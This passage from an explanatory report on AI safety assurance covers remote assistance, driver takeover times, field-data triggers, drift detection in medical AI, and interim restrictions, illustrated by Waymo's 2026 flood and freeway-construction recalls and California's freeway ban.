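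Hiring 100 people for a rare bad evening would be expensive, and it would not help cars that had lost their connection. Reducing requests is usually better. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. If marking the region cut requests in the invented fleet from six per car per hour to one, the work would occupy 17 of the 23 agents.

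But each request that Waymo eliminates also removes a safety check. KQED reports that, according to Waymo, the cars made the 7,000 crossings without incident. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a rate as high as one incident per 2,300 crossings, and remote staff had confirmed some of the crossings. Before removing the confirmation step, engineers would want evidence from cars that crossed without it.

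It also makes sense for a car to check whether help is available before it needs any. If the expected wait is ten minutes, the car can park in a side street instead of driving to a dark junction and requesting help there. The length of the queue, like fog, then becomes a condition for entering a degraded mode.

### Whether the remote advice is good

Remote staff can answer quickly and still give wrong advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) surveyed the main American operators, and every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car. If a car requests help because its perception is unreliable, it may not recognise bad advice, so the independent distance check should stay active while the car follows instructions.

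Network delays matter more when remote staff steer the car than when they answer its questions. At 20 miles an hour, a car travels nearly nine metres a second, so a one-second delay could make remote steering dangerous but would hardly affect a stationary car waiting for permission to cross. Waymo's remote agents only advise its cars. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), network delays differed between companies, which suggests that each company decides for itself how much delay is safe.

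KQED reports that, from July 2026, California law requires operators to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. This limit will be hardest to meet during a disaster, when crews are most likely to call.

### Drivers who have to take over

In privately owned cars, the fallback is often the driver. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and reacted faster in urgent situations.

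The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design, because the slowest drivers need the most protection. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at 70 miles an hour when there was no immediate danger. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers would probably hurry more in an emergency, but a system that allows three seconds would rely on all of them to do so.

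Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they are in full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers who had been looking away from the road needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds and found that drivers given the shorter warning decided sooner but generally made worse decisions. A test that records only reaction times would therefore make short warnings look better than they are.

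UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 310 metres in that time and still has to be driven safely. If the alarm sounded because the car can no longer detect its surroundings properly, the car should start slowing down immediately, using the separate distance sensor, rather than wait for the driver to respond.

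### Cases that can wait for a clinician

Medicine is better suited to a human fallback, because a scan can often wait for a clinician to read it. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept a diagnostic AI's answer or refer the case to a clinician. It learns from past cases with a known correct diagnosis, AI confidence score and clinician's opinion. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right.

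On records from British breast cancer screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers. The study used past cases, so it did not test how clinicians would behave if they received only the difficult ones.

If a new scanner causes the AI to make errors with high confidence, CoDoC will accept them, as would a monitor that reads confidence scores. If the scanner lowers the AI's confidence instead, referrals will surge. A hospital that normally refers 300 of its 1,000 daily scans might have to refer 800, and every hospital with the new scanner could have the same problem in the same week.

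When a system refers a case to a clinician because its own answer is unreliable, it is probably safer to hide that answer until the clinician has made a judgement. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong.

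### Simpler modes in aircraft

Aircraft with computerised flight controls can revert to simpler modes that need fewer sensor readings. This keeps the aircraft controllable, but it may remove protections just as the pilots' work becomes harder.

France's accident investigators found that ice crystals had blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 in 2009, making the readings wrong for less than a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The crew pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

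Other crews had coped with similar losses of airspeed data, so the simpler mode could work. But it relied on pilots who had been monitoring an autopilot to work out what had failed, remember which protections were gone and fly by hand at high altitude, all within seconds. A lane-keeping system that switches off in a bend relies on the driver in a similar way. A better handover keeps as many protections as the remaining sensors can support and shows the person which ones are missing.

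### What caution costs

If each of the hypothetical fleet's roughly 200 false alarms a day led to a ten-minute stop, the cars would spend about 33 hours a day in total blocking roads or parked at the kerb.

Suppose instead that the car slows down immediately but stops only if the alarm lasts for five seconds. If 95% of false alarms end sooner, the fleet makes ten unnecessary stops a day instead of 200. However, cars also begin stopping later after some real errors. The monitor detects about 1.8 hazardous errors a day, and if a tenth of these require the car to begin stopping within five seconds, a car will do so too late about once every five or six days.

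Whether 190 fewer stops a day are worth one late response a week depends on where the cars are. In a side street, pedestrians are close and a stop does little harm, so the car should wait only briefly before stopping. On a motorway, a needless stop is much more dangerous, so the car should usually slow down gently while it checks whether the alarm persists. In both places, the car should skip the wait if the separate distance sensor confirms an obstacle.

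## Finding insufficiencies in field data

An unnecessary stop reduces the fleet's availability, but it is also evidence of where the AI system works badly. Five stops at the same motorway exit in a week probably have a common cause, and engineers may be able to find it before anyone gets hurt. To find it, they need recordings of what happened and a way to tell a real change from chance variation. They also need a way to learn about errors that never trigger an alarm.

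### What sets off a recording

A car cannot keep everything its sensors produce. According to *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving logs, a single vehicle can generate terabytes of data an hour. If each of the 1,000 cars in the invented fleet drives eight hours a day and produces one terabyte an hour, the fleet generates 8,000 terabytes a day, nearly all of it from ordinary driving.

A common solution is a rolling buffer, which keeps only the last half-minute or so of data. A trigger makes the car save, for example, the previous 20 seconds and the next 10. The data from before the trigger is usually more useful for finding the cause, because it may show when a pedestrian first came into view. At one terabyte an hour, each clip takes up about 8 gigabytes, so saving one for each of the fleet's 200 daily false alarms would take less than two terabytes a day.

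Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, describe several kinds of trigger:

- Rule-based triggers apply a threshold to raw signals. Hard braking can start a recording, as can the jolt of a crash.
- Semantic triggers look for particular content, such as a cyclist in the rain.
- Error-based triggers react to a difference between expected and actual behaviour. In shadow mode, for example, software makes driving decisions without controlling the car, and the car saves the moments when they differ from what the driver did.
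- Anomaly triggers compare a scene with existing data and save whatever looks unfamiliar.

Most near misses in field data are found by rules that flag events such as hard braking or a predicted collision less than two seconds away. Others are found through the car's own emergency responses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a BMW team that works around the clock to analyse every manoeuvre in which a customer's car tried to reach a minimal risk condition.

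Reis and colleagues criticise anomaly triggers for using a fixed definition of normal. Until engineers retrain it, such a trigger will save the hundredth recording of a carnival float just as it saved the first. They propose scoring each scene by how much it would add to the existing dataset, so that the car can discard repeats. That makes sense for collecting training data, but engineers need to know about the repeats to tell whether a problem is getting worse, so the car should count each time the trigger fires, even when it discards the recording.

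Engineers will also want new recording triggers when they suspect a new weakness. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) proposes running small, self-contained recording programs on the car's computer. If the manufacturer can replace these programs remotely, it can start collecting examples of the weakness within days.

### Many crashes, one weakness

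Complaints from customers, police and insurers often arrive days after the event, after the rolling buffer has overwritten the recording. A compact log of the car's position, speed and detected objects takes up far less space than raw video, so the car can keep it for weeks. Engineers can then match a complaint to the log by time and place.

Next they have to decide which cases belong together. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how the American road safety regulator did this in its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 377 in which the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not relevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the car hit something in its path. In 145 it lost grip, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while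 the cruise control stayed on.

The frontal crashes involved very different obstacles, including a lorry turning across a highway and a child getting off a school bus, so sorting them by obstacle would have produced many small groups with no obvious connection. But in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that the drivers had not been paying enough attention and that Autopilot's design did too little to keep them attentive. A better way of keeping drivers attentive might have prevented many of these crashes, whatever the obstacle.

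Groups can also be too broad. If "hit something ahead" includes both inattentive drivers and cameras blinded by low sun, a repair for the cameras might reduce the group's total by a third. Engineers could conclude that the repair had partly failed, when it had removed one of two problems.

### Measurements that test a claim

Field data can also show that part of the assurance argument is wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect such errors. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the argument. A camera's rate of missed pedestrians is not an SPI by itself, because whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on whether other sensors detect the pedestrians the camera misses.

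For Hawkins's sign detector, the claim might be that the network detects a stop sign in at least 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Each car could calculate this percentage for every stop sign on its map. If the percentage across the fleet fell to 91%, the claim would be false, even if no car had driven through a stop sign.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) explains that lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fallback, can give an earlier warning. UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also requires them to link the data to the system version that produced it, since averaging data from a bad update with data from the good version before it could hide the problem.

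Some violations are visible only across a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. An incident in one car could be within that budget, so engineers have to look at the fleet's total distance and history.

Violating an indicator's threshold refutes the associated claim, but staying within it does not prove the claim. Ratiu and colleagues point out that measurements may miss some violations and that a large argument contains too many claims to measure them all. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by counting losses that were not preceded by a violation of any lower-level indicator, since each such loss is evidence that the engineers have been measuring the wrong things. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a numerical rule for adjusting confidence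 in a claim as measurements come in.

### Nearly five months to notice a doubling

Suppose the invented fleet averages two near misses of a certain kind a month, and engineers investigate when there are six or more. If the events are independent, the chance of k events in a month is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!, where λ is the monthly average. With λ = 2, six or more occur in 1.7% of months, so engineers get a false alarm about once every five years.

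Suppose a change in the world doubles the true rate to four a month. The chance of six or more in a month is then only 21.5%, so the alarm takes an average of 1/0.215 ≈ 4.7 months to sound, by which time about 19 near misses have occurred. There is a 5% chance that the alarm still hasn't sounded after a year.

| Events that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling | Average time to notice a tripling |
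|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 19 months | 2.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 6 or more | 5 years | 4.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 7 or more | 18 years | 9 months | 2.5 months |

The lowest threshold produces frequent false alarms when engineers apply it to many kinds of event. With 50 kinds, a threshold of six would produce a false alarm in most months, and a threshold of five would produce two or three a month. Real events also cluster, so false alarms will be more common than the formula predicts.

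Engineers can do a little better by carrying evidence over from one month to the next. In a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, they might subtract three from each month's count and add the result to a running total that never falls below zero. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches four, false alarms occur about once every seven years, and it takes about 4.2 months to detect a doubling.

A larger fleet helps more. With ten times as many cars, the normal count would be 20 a month, and an alarm at 31 would have a slightly lower false alarm rate than before. It would detect a doubling in the first month about 94% of the time. But although the alarm would come earlier, the larger fleet would have had about 43 near misses by then, compared with 19 in the smaller one.

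These calculations assume that every event reaches the engineers promptly. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted "several months or more" after the crash (Marquette, 2025, *NHTSA investigating why Tesla reported crashes late*). The rules generally allow five days after the manufacturer learns of a crash. Electrek, a trade news site, quotes the regulator attributing the delays to a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

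### Errors that leave no record

If a network misses a pedestrian entirely, the car does not brake and the network outputs no low confidence score, so nothing triggers a recording. If the pedestrian then steps back onto the kerb, the only evidence is in the raw camera images, which the car overwrites half a minute later. This is another common-cause failure, because the same missed detection keeps the car from braking and from saving the images.

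Remote data from deployed cars can miss even crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly sent crash data only when an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. The car also needed a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. The investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's remote data had missed. Tesla could also learn of crashes in other ways, so it was not necessarily unaware of the other 82%, but its remote data alone could not give a reliable crash rate.

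A recording can also have the wrong label. Cruise's software classified a frontal collision with a pedestrian as a side collision, so an automatic search for frontal collisions would have missed it.

Engineers have three main ways to find what the triggers miss:

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any kind of error, at its true frequency | Rare errors seldom appear in the sample |
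| Offline reprocessing | Errors that are clear in hindsight or to a better model | It needs saved data, and the models may share blind spots |
| Independent reports | Harm that the car never registered | Reports are late and incomplete |

The invented fleet makes about two hazardous errors a day. If the cars save a random 1% of their driving, the sample will contain one of these errors about every 50 days, and people or software will have to check 80 hours of recordings a day to find it. Random sampling is therefore a slow way to discover rare problems, but it is the only one of the three methods that gives an unbiased estimate of how often errors occur, provided the checking is reliable.

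Random checks are especially important when no one usually sees the AI system's output. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has classified as normal. According to the article, incident reports are insufficient because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

Offline reprocessing makes it practical to check many more recordings. A larger model can spend minutes on a scene that the car had to interpret in a fraction of a second. It can also work backwards from later frames, since a pedestrian who is obvious at 10 metres was probably also there a few seconds earlier, at 40 metres. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) uses vision-language models to search recorded drives for details that ordinary labels omit, such as water drops on the lens or a pedestrian hesitating at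 the kerb in the rain. But different language models often make the same errors, and a car's network may also share errors with the larger model that checks it. Comparing the network's output with lidar data or a map would be a more independent test.

Outside reports can also help estimate how many crashes both sources missed. Suppose the cars' recordings show 40 crashes and police reports show 50, with 20 in both. The recordings include 20 of the 50 police cases, or 40%. If the two sources are independent, the recordings also include about 40% of all crashes, which puts the total at about 100. The sources together cover 70 different crashes, so about 30 are in neither. Severe crashes are more likely to appear in both, so the sources aren't independent and the estimate is too low.

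### When the right answer arrives late

In medicine, the AI system's output is usually on record, but nobody may know for weeks or years whether it was right. Hospitals therefore often look for drift, meaning a change in the data that might make the model less accurate. If x is the information about a patient and y is the outcome, three things can change:

- In data drift, the inputs change, or P(x). *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of laboratory values that shift because of new instruments.
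- In label drift, the outcomes become more or less common, or P(y). A severe flu season might increase the share of patients who die.
- In concept drift, the relation between the two changes, or P(y | x). New treatment guidelines can have this effect.

Concept drift can be impossible to detect without data on outcomes. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before, neither the inputs nor the predictions change, but the predictions are now wrong. Naveed and colleagues note that engineers often use the other two kinds of drift as a proxy for performance because they lack the correct answers.

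It takes at least two weeks to score a model that predicts death within two weeks, and a cancer that an AI system missed may not be found until the next screening, years later. This wait adds to the statistical delay. If diagnoses take three months to confirm, a doubling from two to four missed diagnoses a month would take nearly eight months to detect with the alarm set at six. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) therefore describes methods that need correct answers as more suitable for periodic audits than for real-time monitoring. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, recommends tracking changes in the inputs as well as comparing predictions with actual outcomes.

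### Whether drift detectors notice harm

A drift detector is useful as an early warning only if its alarms coincide with real drops in performance. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this by altering chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and brightness changes. They ran two networks on the altered images and compared a detector monitoring the networks' internal features with one monitoring their outputs. The feature detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%.

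The feature detector was more sensitive than the output detector, but partly to changes that did not affect the outputs. The last layer of each network calculates its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 features. If a change δ to the features satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b still equals z. Badea and colleagues made six such changes, which left all 18 outputs the same apart from rounding errors. The feature detector raised an alarm all six times, and the output detector never did.

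The average change in predicted probabilities best indicated how much less accurate those probabilities had become, with a typical error less than half that of a simple guess based on the average drop. But a feature-based measure best indicated how well the networks still ranked sick patients above healthy ones. Hospitals therefore have to decide which kind of deterioration matters before they choose a detector. The X-ray changes were artificial, and neither network had met the researchers' own quality standard. However, a second, exploratory experiment with two better networks also separated harmless changes from harmful ones.

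Results from hospital records are more encouraging. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The detector compared the model's outputs for different groups of patients, without using data on who died. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After one of these changes, the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived fell by 26 percentage points among patients with diseases of the nervous system.

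The detector found no shift over the Covid-19 pandemic as a single period, but it found one in April 2020 when run on two weeks of data at a time. A long period can dilute the effect of a short crisis, but a short period contains fewer patients, which makes small changes harder to detect. The study examined changes chosen in advance, so it is weaker evidence about unexpected ones.

Another approach is to look for disagreement between models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports that its version of this approach raised few false alarms when a shift did no harm, and that it worked on both standard tests and a large hospital dataset. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore and colleagues, 2024) showed on real X-rays that drift signals and overall performance do not always change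 together. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to check a sample of cases, but not to switch the model off.

Hospitals can also monitor how often doctors accept the AI system's findings, but a rising acceptance rate can be misleading. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked staff at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject an AI system's findings on X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, although the AI software had not changed. The researchers suspect automation bias, in which people become too willing to trust a machine. If so, a hospital that used rejected findings as its safety indicator would record an improvement while its staff were becoming less likely to catch the system's errors.

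### Gaps in monitoring practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), report AI 800-4 from the American standards agency NIST, describes similar problems among other users of AI. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The report claims more than 250 participants, but the attendances it lists (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by theme. The report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how common each problem is.

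Participants said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and that it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They also lacked correct answers to compare outputs with, thresholds for deciding when to act, and plans for what to do after finding an anomaly. Some said that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

Errors in generative AI, such as chatbots, can be even harder to find than errors in cars. A false answer can be as fluent as a true one, and there is no physical sign, such as hard braking, to flag it. Companies can ask users for feedback, but one participant expected only unhappy users to answer automatic surveys. A model's developer may also be unable to see how other companies use it, and those companies often cannot inspect the model.

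Cost and privacy also limit monitoring. Participants said some organisations avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and according to the papers in the review, activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share. One compromise is to analyse data where it originates. In the British X-ray study, the software processed the images inside each hospital and sent only summaries to a central dashboard.

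Deleting data protects privacy but can destroy evidence. The same software kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late to re-analyse its inputs and AI outputs. If a car manufacturer had the same limit and an alarm that took nearly five months to trigger, the recordings of the earliest cases would be gone before anyone knew to look for them. Keeping short clips around suspicious events for a year or more, and quickly deleting recordings of ordinary driving, would preserve most of the useful evidence while storing much less personal data.

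## Limiting the risk before a repair exists

When engineers find a dangerous pattern in field data, the operator has to decide quickly how much to restrict the cars until a repair is ready. Unlike a degraded mode, an interim restriction applies even to cars whose monitors have raised no alarm.

### Judging the danger from a handful of events

The expected harm per day depends on how many miles the fleet drives, the share of those miles on which the triggering condition is present, the rate of hazardous errors on those miles, and the average harm per error. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 200,000 miles a day, 5% of them in fog, and makes one hazardous error per 50,000 foggy miles. It then makes one such error every five days, or one per million miles averaged over all driving.

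A ban on driving in fog reduces the share of miles exposed to the error. A lower speed limit in fog reduces the harm per error, and probably the number of errors too. A repair reduces the error rate.

The error rate is also the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. If the fleet has had one such error in 60 days and 12 million miles of driving, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one error per 470 million miles to one per 2.2 million. The average wait for the next error would be more than six years at the lowest rate and 11 days at the highest.

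Severity is usually easier to judge than frequency, because a recording shows what the car was heading for and how fast. One car driving at speed towards road workers can justify a restriction before anyone knows how often it happens. If a car hesitates too long at a roundabout, a restriction can probably wait for more data.

### Choosing what to restrict

The operator has five main options, all of which depend on preparation before release:

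| Action | When it fits | What must already exist | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the map | The danger is at known places | Maps that staff can change remotely | The same danger at places nobody has marked |
| Restrict weather, road type or hours | The danger has recognisable conditions | Adjustable limits and a way to detect the conditions | Conditions that arise mid-trip or go undetected |
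| Switch off a function | The car can manage without it | A separate switch, and tests with the function off | Problems in the remaining functions |
| Return to an older version | A recent update caused the problem | A stored version that works with current sensors and maps | Every problem the update had repaired |
| Stop operating | No narrower limit is credible | A way to bring the cars in safely | Harm to people who relied on the service |

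Restrictions on operating hours can be very narrow. Waymo received a letter citing 19 cases of its robotaxis passing stopped school buses in Texas, with a request not to operate at certain times. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had complied.

Limits on weather, speed and road type work best as settings outside the neural network, so that staff can tighten the fog limit, for example, without changing the network. Switches that turn off individual functions need more preparation, because each one creates a slightly different version of the car to test. Ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, too many to test thoroughly, so engineers might approve only a few, such as "no motorways" or "no driving above 30 miles an hour".

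The operator also needs confirmation that every car has received the restriction. If a restriction removes 90% of a car's exposure but reaches only 80% of the cars, it removes 72% of the fleet's exposure. A car that has been offline could check for new limits before it starts a trip. Cars already on a motorway when a motorway ban arrives should leave at the next suitable exit, since a ban that took effect instantly might make them stop on the motorway.

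A robotaxi company, which owns its cars, can limit the risk more easily than a manufacturer whose customers may have to accept an update or act on a warning.

### What each day of delay costs

Let r be the number of hazardous encounters per day without a restriction, T the number of days until the repair, d the delay in days before the restriction begins, and e the share of exposure it removes. The expected number of encounters before the repair is rd + r(1 − e)(T − d). For the invented fleet, r = 0.2 and T = 60, which gives the earlier figure of 12 encounters with no restriction.

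| Delay before the restriction | Removes 50% of exposure | Removes 90% | Removes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 days | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 days | 6.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 9.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

A restriction that removes 90% of the exposure leaves about one encounter if it starts immediately. If it starts 30 days late, six encounters occur before it begins, so how well it works then makes little difference.

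Engineers may want a week to work out exactly which roads or weather to exclude. If the fleet runs unrestricted during that week, and the more precise restriction then removes 99% of encounters instead of 90%, the expected number of encounters is 1.5, compared with 1.2 if the cruder restriction is imposed immediately. Starting with the cruder restriction and replacing it after a week reduces the number to about 0.25.

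The formula leaves out any harm the restriction causes. Suppose the triggering condition occurs only on motorways, where the fleet drives 40,000 miles a day, and a motorway ban replaces those miles with 50,000 a day on ordinary roads. If the cars have one injury crash per 2 million miles on motorways and one per million on ordinary roads, the ban adds 1.8 injury crashes over 60 days. It prevents 12 hazardous encounters, so it reduces the number of injury crashes only if more than 15% of those encounters would have injured someone. The ban could still be worthwhile below 15%, because hitting a road worker at motorway speed is worse than most crashes on ordinary roads.

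### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather and reports no injuries.

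The car had detected the water, so the weakness was in its response. An alarm for undetected floods would not have helped.

Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems and involved a formal defect report and a remedy, but no workshop visits.

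Waymo could act this quickly because it owned every car and could already adjust the maps and the conditions under which the cars operated. In the notation above, d was close to zero. The value of e is harder to judge, because a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, when a weather-based restriction would not apply.

On 11 May, three weeks after the event, Waymo's cars were safer only because the restriction kept them off some of the roads where it might happen again. NHTSA's letter of that date, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the final remedy as still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

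### Closed lanes on American freeways

Waymo's trouble with closed freeways lasted much longer, and the company restricted its cars more than once. It described the spring events in the June version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and the repair in a July amendment. For the autumn, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe a later filing.

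| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th | Waymo |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures | Waymo |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo |
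| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again | Waymo |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 driving systems | Waymo |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software and, from 25 June, begins to return to freeways | Waymo |
| 1 October – 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times | Waymo |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Waymo |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones | Waymo |
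| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways | State regulator |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, with no final repair ready | Waymo |

Waymo's filing does not specify how much freeway driving the April restriction covered or when it ended. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the May restriction halted the company's freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), confirms that Waymo used the restriction in place of a repair that did not yet exist.

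The date of the return is less clear. Waymo told NHTSA that the return began on 25 June, but Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. A day later, Barmann (2026) still expected the Bay Area's return in the coming days, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. A gradual return in which public rides resumed last would fit all three accounts.

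### Why the problem came back

After the Phoenix events, Waymo's April measures focused on closures, including planned ones like those whose ramp signs its cars had missed. A month later in the Bay Area, its cars entered construction zones by driving between cones from the next lane, a route the measures had evidently not covered. Waymo gave two causes, which could act together: the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, and it had failed to recognise the construction zone.

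The June repair was wider: Waymo improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles there, added measures to keep cars out of planned zones, and let remote staff help more if a car entered one anyway. Slowing down is the most general of these changes because it can limit the harm however the car got in, but it only works if the car detects that it might be in a construction zone.

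The autumn filing, as Wilkins quotes it, again describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so the June software had not solved recognition for every closure. It may have worked for the layouts Waymo had studied and failed on others, or a later update may have made recognition worse. The public accounts do not establish the cause. They also omit freeway mileage, so the 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn do not show whether the rate fell.

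Eight days after the first Phoenix entry, five more happened on a single day. A freeway ban on 11 April would have prevented all five, although few companies would halt freeway driving after one event without a collision. The decision in October looks easier. By then Waymo knew of 13 entries and had told NHTSA that it had a remedy, so even one new entry was evidence that the remedy was incomplete. A ban after the first autumn entry would have prevented the other ten.

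The average rate is also misleading because the entries were clustered. All 13 spring entries happened on three dates, probably because one badly understood closure can affect every car that passes it. If several cars reached the same cones on 18 May, closing that stretch to the fleet within minutes of the first entry might have protected the rest. The operator would need an automatic rule for this, because a committee meeting the next day would act too late.

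### The regulator's account and the company's

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits in the state, found that the company's freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard" and that the autumn incidents had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the two events behind the DMV's freeway ban. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

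Waymo stressed that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". The lack of collisions is good news but weak evidence of safety. If the 11 autumn entries were independent, a collision chance as high as 24% per entry would still be consistent with that record at 95% confidence. The total of 24 entries in seven months is also hard to reconcile with "largely isolated".

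The DMV's order covers commercial service and driverless testing on every freeway in California, but not surface streets. According to Potter, Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company also paused freeway driving outside California, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company's cars had been able to use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

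The biggest change is who decides when the restriction ends. In spring, Waymo imposed and lifted its restrictions itself. In California, the company now has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. The state had announced stronger oversight and enforcement in April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). An outside decision-maker may keep a restriction longer than necessary, but the company has an incentive to lift it too early.

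Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on the repair and was keeping all 4,488 recalled vehicles off freeways as the interim remedy.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the November freeway recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a robotaxi had a collision after following an officer's directions at a junction, when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Unlike in the freeway case, Waymo had already repaired the cars, finishing the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. A map change would have done little to prevent such collisions, since police can direct traffic at any junction. A better interim rule might be for a car that loses sight of an officer to stay put and ask remote staff for help.

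### When the previous version is safe

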